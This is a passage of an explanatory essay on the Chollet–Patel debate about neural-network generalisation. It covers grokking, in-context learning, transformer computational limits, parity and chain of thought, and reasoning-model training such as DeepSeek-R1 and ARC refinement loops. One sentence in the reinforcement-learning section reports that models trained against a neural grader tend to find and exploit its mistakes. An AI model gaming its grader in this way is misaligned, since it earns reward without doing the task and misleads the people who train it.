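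Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a network that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It had learned to add by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, 7 is a turn of 210 degrees and 8 is a turn of 240. Together they make 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, so the answer is 3. The network did the same on a circle with 113 positions:

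1. It turned each input number a into the sine and cosine of an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number.
2. It combined the sines and cosines of the two inputs, using standard trigonometric identities, to get the sine and cosine of the two angles added together.
3. It gave every possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.

With k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which leaves little margin for error. The network added up the scores for five values of k, and the five waves all peak together only at the right answer. When Nanda and colleagues deleted these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Deleting all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

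Although test accuracy jumped suddenly, the network learned gradually. It memorised the training sums, then built the rotation circuit, and finally lost the memorised answers. The jump came in this last phase, which depended on weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every parameter a little at each step. Only parameters that keep reducing the loss stay large. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, or pressure towards simpler solutions, and the networks did not grok without regularisation.

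Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained why the general circuit replaces the one that memorises. A circuit that memorises has to grow with every new example, whereas a general circuit already gives the right answer. Above some critical amount of data, the general circuit therefore needs smaller parameters to give equally confident answers, and weight decay favours it. As they predicted, a network that had grokked went back to memorising when they trained it further on a dataset below the critical size, and it lost its ability to do unseen sums. Another network, trained on a dataset near the critical size, stopped at 83 per cent accuracy with a mixture of both circuits. The compression argument holds in these small experiments, with the size of the parameters in place of the number of bits.

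Grokking counts against the idea that gradient descent can only store examples and estimate between them. The symbols had no order, so the network had to learn which numbers were close together before it could use their closeness. But it only filled gaps in a single table, which is local generalisation on Chollet's scale, and its training sample was dense, at 30 per cent of all possible cases. A network trained on addition modulo 113 cannot do addition modulo 127, because it has no symbols for the numbers from 113 to 126.

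Researchers later tested whether grokking also happens outside arithmetic tables. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and also removed the delay from arithmetic tasks. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that language models of practical size also change from memorising to generalising, at different times for different groups of data. But longer training does not guarantee that a model will learn a general rule. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a model with 10.6 million parameters was trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million steps and reached about 98 per cent accuracy on familiar kinds of problem, but got none of the held-out ones right.

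### Memorisation plus regularisation

Chollet was unimpressed by grokking, telling Patel that people had observed it for decades and that it was an instance of minimum description length. He said a network first stores a point-by-point table of answers, then prunes it until what remains is simple enough to generalise. "You're doing memorization plus regularization," he said. Patel asked, "A.k.a. generalization?" and Chollet agreed that it "absolutely leads to generalization".

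The research supports Chollet's account of the mechanism. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, two statistical methods that use no neural network, and suggested that it can occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. But "memorisation" describes the result poorly. A list of the 30 per cent of sums that the network was trained on would take about 26,000 bits and would be useless for any other sum. The rotation circuit works for the whole table, and by the end of training the network has discarded most of what it memorised.

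So far the disagreement is mostly about what "memorisation" means. Chollet and Patel both thought that compression produces generalisation and that language models generalise to some extent. Chollet used "memorisation" for any program that training has fixed in the parameters, however many cases it covers. Patel thought that nobody would use the word that way when talking about a child.

Researchers can test whether any of those fixed programs is general enough to learn a task that was not in the training data. They train a network on some tasks, freeze its parameters and give it examples of other tasks. If the network learns the new tasks from the examples, one of its stored programs is a program for learning.

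### In-context learning as a learned algorithm

The best-known early evidence came from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) compared eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on tasks described or demonstrated in the prompt. On one simple task, removing stray symbols from a word, extra examples helped the large models much more than the small ones. Across 42 benchmarks, average scores also rose faster with size when the prompt contained examples than when it contained none, although Brown and colleagues warn against treating this average as a rigorous measure.

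Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models are better at learning from a prompt. They left open whether a model was learning a new task or recognising one it had seen in training, which is what Chollet and Patel disagreed about. Internet text is too large and varied to settle this by searching it, so later researchers built small artificial settings in which they controlled every task.

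Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression. Their problem resembles working out the prices in a shop that sells eight kinds of fruit and doesn't display them. Each receipt gives the quantities and a total that is slightly wrong. After up to 16 receipts, the model has to predict the total for the next basket. Each list of eight prices is one task, and the researchers varied the number of different lists in training. (In the real experiment, the prices and quantities were random numbers that could be negative.)

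A model could do this in two ways. It could assume that the shop is one it encountered in training, and average the stored price lists according to how well each fits the receipts. This gives the lowest possible error on the training shops but fails in new ones. Or it could work the prices out afresh, using a standard statistical method called ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the quantities on the receipts, y holds the totals, σ² is the size of the errors in the totals, and ŵ holds the estimated prices. I is the identity matrix, and the term containing it keeps the estimates from becoming extreme when there are few receipts. Ridge regression is the best possible method for new shops.

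With up to about 64 price lists, the model behaved as if it were looking up stored shops. With more lists it moved towards ridge regression, with a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Just below the threshold, giving the model more receipts from the same shops made it rely more on lookup. Above it, more receipts brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though lookup would have given a lower training error, and it did about as well as possible on price lists it had never seen. A smaller model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 lists.

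The threshold also grew slowly. It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ lists for 8, 16 and 32 prices per list, so it doubled when the number of prices doubled, whereas the number of lists needed to cover all the possibilities densely grows exponentially. This is a problem for Chollet's claim that a fitted curve needs a dense sample, because the network learned a method that worked across a space it had barely sampled. But the new tasks were all of one kind. The model learned to find new prices, and it didn't have to notice other kinds of change, such as a shop starting to give discounts.

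Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explained the threshold as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Their formula for the model's preference is, in simplified form,

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

where a positive η means that the model mostly memorises and a negative one that it mostly generalises. N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. More tasks make memorising more complex, so ΔK rises. The formula has three adjustable numbers: α, γ and a third, β, inside ΔK, which sets how heavily complexity counts. With these fitted, it predicted the behaviour of small transformers almost perfectly in regression and two other settings.

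Less encouragingly, the formula also predicts that a model that has learned the general method can later switch to memorising if training goes on long enough, because the first term keeps growing with N. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift in that direction even with many tasks, and concluded that Raventós and colleagues had been wrong to think that, above the threshold, long training only strengthens the general method. But the time before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks, and the switch might never happen if the tasks are so numerous that both strategies give nearly the same answers. Internet text may be varied enough to prevent the switch, but nobody knows, because it is unclear how to divide such text into tasks and count them, as Raventós and colleagues pointed out.

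### Whether size helps

If limited capacity makes a model generalise, as the compression argument holds, then scaling up should reduce the pressure to generalise. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their smaller model raised the number of tasks it needed before it generalised, though enlarging the bigger one made no difference. Weight decay lowered that number. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, which is consistent with a weaker penalty on complexity.

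Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, described learning as a race between memorising and generalising. They trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured separately how long each size took to memorise random answers. Small models often learned the general rule without first memorising the table, even when they had the capacity to do so. Larger models memorised faster, so they memorised the table first and learned the rule later. More data could reverse this, because larger tables take longer to memorise. Song and Ye predicted from their measurements that above a modulus of about 168, no size of model would consistently show this delay. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried did. Extra parameters are therefore less likely to make a model memorise first when the data grow too, as Patel's argument assumes they will.

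Large models also have an advantage that the simple compression argument leaves out. In the interview, Chollet said that success on school mathematics problems was "not really a size issue" and had more to do with the training data. Patel replied that small models fail to learn the necessary circuits even when trained on such data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar claim in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They pretrained models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted examples of two invented tasks at controlled rates, from about 1,000 in every batch of text to one in every ten batches. One task was to compare 100 arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. They held out half of the possible examples for testing.

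Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also did well on held-out examples. In a small network, updates from common text overwrite what it has learned from a rare example before the next one arrives. A larger network keeps some of it and can build on it. Spare memory therefore helped these models find a general rule, whereas it delayed one in the modular division experiments. Huang and colleagues also argue from the scaling laws that a small model will never learn some parts of its data, even with unlimited training. This supports Patel, but Chollet was right that the data matter, since making a task more common also helped. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient than enlarging the model.

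These models learned more procedures as they grew, but the experiment doesn't show that the procedures became better at learning new tasks. *Scaling Laws and In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses that question in theory. It derives an error for in-context learning of

ε ∝ (ND)^(−1/(2(h+1)))

where N and D measure the size of the model and its data, and h is the number of levels in the hierarchy of tasks. For a one-level hierarchy, halving the error requires 16 times as much scale, measured as N times D. For two levels it requires 64 times, and for three levels 256. If real models follow this law, scaling keeps improving their ability to learn from a prompt, but each extra level makes the next improvement four times as expensive. A system could then be on the path to fluid intelligence, as Patel believed, and still be unable to get there at any affordable size.

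The experiments since 2023 used small models, and none tested whether pretraining alone keeps making frontier models' in-context learning more general. Developers now also train frontier models to reason, so their scores don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

### Sample efficiency, brains and the human range

Patel also pointed out that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they need fewer examples to learn something. Chollet's own definition of intelligence is based on how efficiently a system learns, but it also takes account of what the system already knows. He said larger models learn faster because they have more reusable building blocks, and only when new material resembles what they have learned before. They would still fail at something truly unfamiliar, such as an ARC puzzle. Patel's counterexample was a model that translated a rare language after reading a grammar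 book in its prompt. Chollet thought the model had found a suitable template in its training data. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how new the task really was.

Patel also argued that the models of 2024 were too small. He estimated that they had under a trillion parameters, while the human brain has 10 to 30 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. By that count the models were at least ten times too small, so he didn't find it surprising that they couldn't do everything people can. When Chollet said that self-driving cars use the same type of network and can't adapt to a new city, Patel replied that apes have neurons too but are less intelligent because their brains are smaller.

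The comparison is rough, because synapses and parameters are different things and nobody knows how many parameters it takes to match a synapse. It also fits poorly with the ARC results of the time. Cole's system had only 240 million parameters but scored about 35 per cent, far above much larger models whose parameters stayed frozen. This doesn't show that size is unimportant, because its developers had trained it on millions of generated puzzles and it adapted to each new one. But the larger models can't have done so badly mainly because they were too small.

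Patel also noted that many people miss questions on Raven's matrices that others find trivial, yet everyone agrees that both groups have general intelligence. If small biological differences can account for this range, a model that fails such questions might be low on the same scale and still improving. Chollet replied that differences in human intelligence are mostly genetic and that no amount of training data would turn someone who is not very intelligent into Einstein. He concluded that progress requires a better architecture.

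Genetic differences don't establish that conclusion, because genes can affect the size of a brain as well as its design. Patel mentioned that brain size and intelligence are correlated. He also said that people who talk about scaling usually include improvements in architecture, and gave the example of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which matched the original GPT-4 while its output cost one fifty-seventh as much. The dispute here is again partly about what "scaling" means, since scaling that includes new architectures is compatible with much of what Chollet wanted. People vary in intelligence, but they all learn new tasks from a few examples, so the variation among them doesn't show that a language model is on the same scale.

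Patel suggested that because language models learn to reproduce what people write, training should produce certain circuits in the model if that writing requires them. But different mechanisms can produce the same output. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how, even for modular addition, changing the training settings led networks to learn a different circuit. Researchers named it the "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" that Nanda and colleagues had found. Human writing also leaves out most of the thinking behind it, so a model could match much of the writing without learning to think the way people do.

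The last argument came from the AI researcher Trenton Bricken, an earlier guest on the podcast. As Patel reported it, Bricken's hypothesis is that intelligence is just associative memory arranged in levels. An associative memory uses one item to retrieve others connected with it. On this view, Sherlock Holmes can identify a murderer from a few clues because he has learned high-level associations between kinds of clue and kinds of crime. If Bricken is right, enlarging the memory and adding levels should eventually produce intelligence.

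Chollet had just said that memory and intelligence are separate components. He answered Bricken's hypothesis by saying that a general system needs to search as well as remember. Holmes's cases could illustrate either view. Holmes's associations may suggest a suspect at once, but if no familiar pattern fits, he has to build a new explanation and check it against the clues. Bricken's hypothesis can allow for this only if memory can store a method of building and checking explanations. The regression experiments show that training can store one simple learning method in a network's parameters, but a method for handling unfamiliar kinds of problems would have to be far more general.

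## Does a neural network's form limit how far it can generalise?

Chollet thought a network could not hold such a general method, because a parametric curve allows only local generalisation. He offered no proof in the interview, but parts of the claim are precise enough to test with mathematics and small experiments.

### Interpolation in high dimensions

In the earlier example of squaring numbers, 3.5 lay between the known points and 20 lay beyond them. When each data point consists of many numbers, "between" is usually defined as inside the convex hull of the known points. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting the value at a new point is called interpolation if the point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

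By this definition, neural networks almost never interpolate, as Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They start from an older theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the others unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and about 6 × 10²⁷ for 200. The intuition, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that high-dimensional volume concentrates near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5 per cent of the radius contains 99.4 per cent of the volume, so a new point is usually further out, in some direction, than all the others.

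Real images behave in the same way. Balestriero and colleagues examined a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The network represents each picture internally as 512 numbers. When the researchers used only 10 of those numbers, 90 per cent of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30. Such networks still classify new photographs accurately, so the claim that "a curve can only interpolate" is false if it means that a network can handle only points inside the hull of its data.

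Chollet can accept this result, because by interpolation he means interpolation on a manifold, a smooth surface that can curve through a space with many more dimensions. Most arrangements of pixels look like noise, and the few that look like a handwritten 4 form a thin, curved surface among them. Averaging two 4s pixel by pixel gives a blurred double image, but moving along the surface from one to the other gives a legible 4 at every step. *Fundamentals of machine learning*, the publisher Manning's overview of a chapter in Chollet's textbook, says that networks learn smooth approximations of such surfaces and generalise well when the training data cover the surface densely.

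The same point can count as interpolation under one meaning and extrapolation under the other. If the known points all lie on a circle, any new point on it falls outside the polygon that joins them, so the hull definition counts it as extrapolation, even though a network that has learned the circle only has to estimate between two close neighbours. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found support for Chollet's picture. In the last hidden layer of typical networks, most test points did lie inside the hull, and closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

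However, the claim is harder to test if the interpolation happens in a learned space, because training determines which inputs end up close together. The network that learned modular addition arranged arbitrary symbols around a circle, and a smooth function on that circle gave the right answer for the whole table. When Patel asked why creativity could not be "interpolation in a higher dimension", he was suggesting that larger models learn better spaces of this kind. Geometry cannot show how general the resulting rules can be, so researchers have to ask what a network can compute.

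### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a weighted average called attention brings information from other tokens into each token, and a small network then transforms the result. The layers run one after another, but each one processes all the tokens at once. A model with 100 layers therefore does 100 successive rounds of computation whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand.

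Theorists compare this with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which is on when more than half of its inputs are on. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided it stores numbers with realistic precision. TC⁰ is weak by the standards of computer science, but it includes adding and multiplying long numbers, so this limit can't explain the mistakes in addition that Chollet's textbook describes.

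Tracking a shell game is probably outside TC⁰. Suppose five different objects sit under five cups, someone reads out a long list of swaps, and the model has to give the final order. There are only 120 possible orders, so a person with a pencil can keep up easily. But a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't answer in one pass for lists of every length, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the conjecture that the two classes differ as widely believed, but nobody has proved it. Deciding whether any route connects two points in a network is another likely example, according to *Let Me Think!* (2025).

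According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), widening a transformer of fixed depth does not take it beyond TC⁰ unless the width grows faster than any fixed power of the input length, which is impractical. Adding layers does help, and even letting their number grow with the logarithm of the input length is probably enough to solve some problems outside TC⁰. A larger model could therefore follow a longer list of swaps, but each model would still fail beyond some length.

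This is a real limit on form, and it holds at any scale. But it comes from the number of successive steps, not from the smoothness of the curve. It also has little to do with novelty, since following a shell game is routine.

### What changes when the model writes out its steps

A language model normally produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains if it can write intermediate tokens in this way before answering. Their central result is

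TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

where n is the length of the input. It means that if a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, can solve a problem in about t(n) steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about t(n) tokens.

The proof constructs such a transformer. Each token it writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved along its tape. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the moves to get the machine's current position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol written at that step. This takes a fixed number of layers, so each step needs only one pass.

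| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Adding long numbers |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ | No known gain |
| About n | At least every task that requires tracking a fixed number of states | The shell game |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

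An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proved the result for about log n steps, tightening Merrill and Sabharwal's original bound. Their proof also assumes a slightly idealised form of attention and a small change to the usual design. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with the standard form of attention can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of steps they can write.

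A transformer's parameters don't change between passes, so it evaluates the same fitted curve each time. But running it in a loop supplies more successive steps, and the text it writes serves as memory. With suitable parameters, the whole system can therefore run any polynomial-time algorithm, even though its learned part is a curve. That includes a simple version of the program search Chollet recommends, though a transformer would run it very inefficiently. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves say that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical.

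Chollet could answer that a network run in a loop is already the "different type of model" he asked for. But his objection would then be to networks answering in a single pass, which is the weak reading of his argument.

### Parity in one pass and step by step

Even if some setting of the parameters solves a task, gradient descent may not find it. Researchers often study this using parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones.

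The string 10110100 has four ones, so the answer is "even". In one pass, a transformer could use attention to average the bits, which gives 4/8, or 0.5. Later layers must then output "even" for averages of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and "odd" for the values halfway between them.

Step by step, the model keeps a running answer, starting from 0, and reverses it whenever the next bit is a 1:

tᵢ = tᵢ₋₁ XOR xᵢ

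Here xᵢ is the next bit, tᵢ is the running answer, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For this string the model writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the last 0 means "even".

Both methods are possible. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that a transformer with one layer cannot compute parity in a single pass, but one with two layers can. They also built a four-layer version that avoids the unrealistic assumptions of earlier designs. Yet transformers trained to give the parity of long strings directly usually fail to learn it, or learn it for one length and fail on longer strings.

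Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced the difficulty to sensitivity, the number of input bits for which flipping that bit alone would change the answer. Every bit matters to parity, so a string of 1,000 bits has a sensitivity of 1,000. In the averaging method, flipping one bit moves the average by only 0.001 but must reverse the answer. A parameter error that shifted every average by 0.001 would therefore make every answer wrong. Hahn and Rofin proved a similar result for any one-pass transformer that computes parity. For long enough inputs, even very small random changes to its parameters ruin its answers. Although a solution exists, gradient descent is unlikely to reach it because it is an isolated point in the space of possible parameters.

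They checked this on strings of 4 to 30 bits, training ten networks from different random starting points for each length and task, then adding a little random noise to the parameters. For parity, the noise did steadily more damage as the strings got longer. The damage was far smaller, and hardly grew with length, when the task was to report the majority bit or the first bit. When a network wrote out the running answer, the damage stayed small even at about 300 bits, because each step depends on only two bits.

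In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin gave networks part of the table for a random function of ten bits. The networks filled in the rest with a less sensitive function than the real one. This supports Chollet's view that smooth curves are a poor fit for exact rules. Hahn and Rofin speculate that this bias is a basic limitation of computing in parallel with a fixed number of layers, but find that taking more steps overcomes it.

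Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved a result that seems to make the one-pass problem worse. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, they showed that the parameter settings that compute parity take up zero volume in the space of all settings, so a random starting point almost certainly misses them. But their proof also covers the task of reporting the first bit, which transformers learned well in earlier experiments. "Unlearnable" in this theory means that training won't find one setting that works for arbitrarily long strings, though a network can still succeed at the lengths people use.

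When a model writes out its steps, one wrong step makes all the later ones wrong unless a second error cancels it. If a model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will give the right parity for 1,000 bits only about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The theorems about computation assume that every step is perfect. But each written token is either 0 or 1, so small inaccuracies inside the network disappear at every step unless they are large enough to change the token.

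### Why training can miss a solution that exists

In a harder version of the task, only some of the bits count and the network has to learn which. A guess that includes one wrong bit agrees with the right answer on exactly half of all strings, no better than chance. Such a guess therefore gives both gradient descent and program search almost no indication of how to improve.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proved that gradient descent needs an exponential number of steps to learn this task if the training data contains no intermediate results. The proof covers any neural network whose gradients are not extremely large. Networks trained on the intermediate results can learn the task efficiently. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extended the negative result to a limited set of examples, but pointed out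 that it applies when the network learns only from a gradient averaged over them. Gaussian elimination, which compares the examples with one another, needs only about as many examples as there are bits. The obstacle is therefore the learning procedure, and a different one could avoid it.

Training on the steps can even let a network learn the one-pass solution. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a transformer with log₂ k layers, where k is the number of bits that affect the answer. Training has one stage per layer and gradually moves the written steps into the network. With slightly more than n² examples at each stage for strings of n bits, the trained network almost certainly answers correctly without writing out any steps. It learns a function that it could not have learned from the answers alone, even though its form stays the same.

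### Longer inputs and new combinations

One way to test whether a network has learned a general rule is to train it on short inputs and test it on longer ones, which researchers call length generalisation. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers with fixed numerical precision agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all longer strings too. So if such a transformer can express the correct rule, a trained one that matches the rule on all those short strings will also match it on all longer ones. But there are more than 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, and real training uses only a sample of the possible strings.

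In practice, how well transformers generalise to longer inputs depends heavily on the task. Those that learn to report the majority bit usually keep working on longer strings, whereas those that learn parity usually don't. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) describes a conjecture that a transformer can generalise to longer inputs when the task has a simple program in RASP, a small programming language designed to match what transformer layers do. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that scaling laws fail to predict this ability, and that adding parameters or examples often doesn't determine it. This evidence counts against the expectation that larger pretraining runs alone will produce ever more general rules.

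*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that careful tuning does not reliably produce large gains in length either. Its models solved Sudoku puzzles by reasoning in segments and summarising as they went. Each segment was about as long as those in training, but the total amount of reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. The paper calls this much simpler than true length generalisation, but the result shows how a system can go far beyond its training even though each step is only local generalisation, in Chollet's sense.

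Other experiments keep the inputs the same size but combine familiar elements in new ways. A model might see red circles and blue squares in training, then have to recognise a red square. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied how many values each visual concept could take and how many combinations appeared in training. Accuracy fell by 27 to 95 per cent on combinations the models had not seen. More images of the same combinations didn't solve the problem, but more varied concepts and combinations helped, as more varied tasks had in the regression experiments.

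*COGITAO* (2025) tested whether larger models do better on visual reasoning tasks that required new combinations. It compared two kinds of transformer at 1, 5 and 25 million parameters, each trained on 100,000 examples. The larger models did not perform significantly better. The paper acknowledges that other researchers have found a benefit from scaling. Its largest model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier language model, so the result is weak evidence about models of that size.

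### What remains of the substrate claim

None of these results shows that a system whose only learned part is a fitted curve can generalise only locally. The strong reading of Chollet's argument depends on such a limit, and the proofs about written steps count against there being one. Those proofs don't show that a network can be trained to have fluid intelligence, but they do mean we can't rule it out just because the network is a curve.

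The weak reading has better support. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer that answers in one pass can't solve every problem that needs many successive steps, whatever its size. But a familiar problem can need many steps, and an unfamiliar one may need only a few. The small transformers that learned ridge regression, for example, worked out new price lists in a single pass. For this limit to support a claim about fluid intelligence, Chollet would have to show that unfamiliar tasks usually require a long search. That is plausible for ARC, where the rule is short but a solver may have to try many rules before finding it.

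For a model that writes out its steps, the argument needs the further premise that training won't find the general procedures the model can run. The parity experiments make this premise plausible for training on answers alone, but they also show that it can be false when the training data include the steps. Pretraining text includes only some of those steps. Developers can provide more of them, or reward a model for finding its own. No theorem about curves can settle whether that is enough, because it depends on the training method and the task.

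## How deliberate reasoning was added to language models, and whose view it supports

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, three months after Chollet's interview. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Patel's friends had predicted something very similar and expected it to be a fairly simple addition, while Chollet had called it the hard part. Patel reported that his friends compared pretraining to skimming textbooks and thought a model still needed a more deliberate way to engage with the material.

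Developers have since added deliberate reasoning in several ways, often in combination. The methods differ mainly in what they change while a system works on a problem: the text in the model's context, the model's parameters or a program outside the model.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

OpenAI has published few details of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its algorithm in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, began as an ordinary pretrained model. DeepSeek then trained it on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a computer can check, repeating four steps about 10,000 times:

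1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with a chain of thought before each answer.
2. Fixed rules give each answer a reward, mainly for a correct result. For mathematics, the training program compares the result with the known answer, and for code it runs tests.
3. The program works out how much better or worse each answer did than the average answer to the same question.
4. It changes the model's parameters slightly, so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

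The number from step 3 is called the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 answers. Without the safeguards that stop the model from changing too fast, step 4 is

θ ← θ + η Σ_i A_i ∇log π(o_i | q)

where π(o_i | q) is the probability that the model writes answer o_i to question q. In pretraining, the model becomes more likely to produce text that people wrote. Here it becomes more likely to produce those of its own texts that earned a reward.

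Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

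The rules covered only the result and the format, so the reasoning could take any form. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer chains of thought and more often checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Its average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek gave it no human-written solutions to imitate at this stage, though its pretraining text must have contained many. Because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, DeepSeek added thousands of readable example chains and further rounds of training for the finished model, R1.

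The training method has few steps and builds on an existing pretrained model, as Patel's friends had expected. But it depends on checking answers automatically. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade answers to reasoning tasks, because in large training runs a model tends to find and exploit the grader's mistakes. The method therefore helps less with questions that have no checkable answer.

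### Training on the problem itself

Test-time training, which Jack Cole's system used, became standard among the leading entrants in the ARC competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) credits it with the top scores in 2024 and 2025. The system treats the puzzle's few demonstrations as training data, and usually creates more by rotating the grids or swapping their colours. It runs gradient descent on these examples, answers with the adjusted network, and then restores the original parameters for the next puzzle. Chollet told Patel that without this step Cole's system solved only 1 or 2 per cent of the puzzles.

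CompressARC, a later system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses no pretraining. It starts with 76,000 random parameters and trains for about 20 minutes on a single puzzle. Following the minimum description length principle, it uses gradient descent alone to look for the shortest description of that puzzle, with no search through separate candidate programs. It solved a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. This score is modest but hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim that a fitted curve needs dense examples, because the network had only a few demonstrations. Liao and Gu did, however, build helpful assumptions about grids into the network, such as treating colours as interchangeable.

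### Programs that a system writes, runs and revises

A refinement loop alternates between proposing solutions and checking them. In the made-up puzzle from the first section, the right answer was a row with one cell for each shape, in the colour of the largest shape. A language model might first write a Python program that counts the shapes and always draws the row in red. When the program runs, its output is correct for the first demonstration but red instead of green for the second. Given this result, the model keeps the counting and changes the colour rule. The new program passes both demonstrations, so the system runs it on the test grid.

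Greenblatt's system relied mainly on making many attempts, whereas a refinement loop uses each failure to guide the next attempt. This addresses the main weakness of program search, because a language model can often identify from a wrong output which part of the program to change.

ARC Prize (2025) describes several refinement loops. Eric Pang's system writes Python and builds up a library of useful functions as it goes. Jeremy Berman's system writes its programs in plain language, and a language model carries them out. The company Poetiq put a refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro without changing the model. A chain of thought can also contain this kind of loop. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Google's Deep Think system used 138,000.

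Agents extend the loop to longer tasks. An agent is a language model that takes an action, such as searching a database or running code, reads the result and chooses its next action. Its parameters normally stay fixed and it can read only a limited amount of text at once, so developers let it save notes and reuse them later. Some agents also write their own tools, as Pang's system does on a small scale with its library. Saved notes and tools let a system accumulate knowledge without changing the network.

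### Base models with many attempts

R1-Zero's training could reward only answers the model already gave some of the time, so reinforcement learning might add no new ability and only make a model use its best existing reasoning more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving trained models and their base models many attempts and comparing the results.

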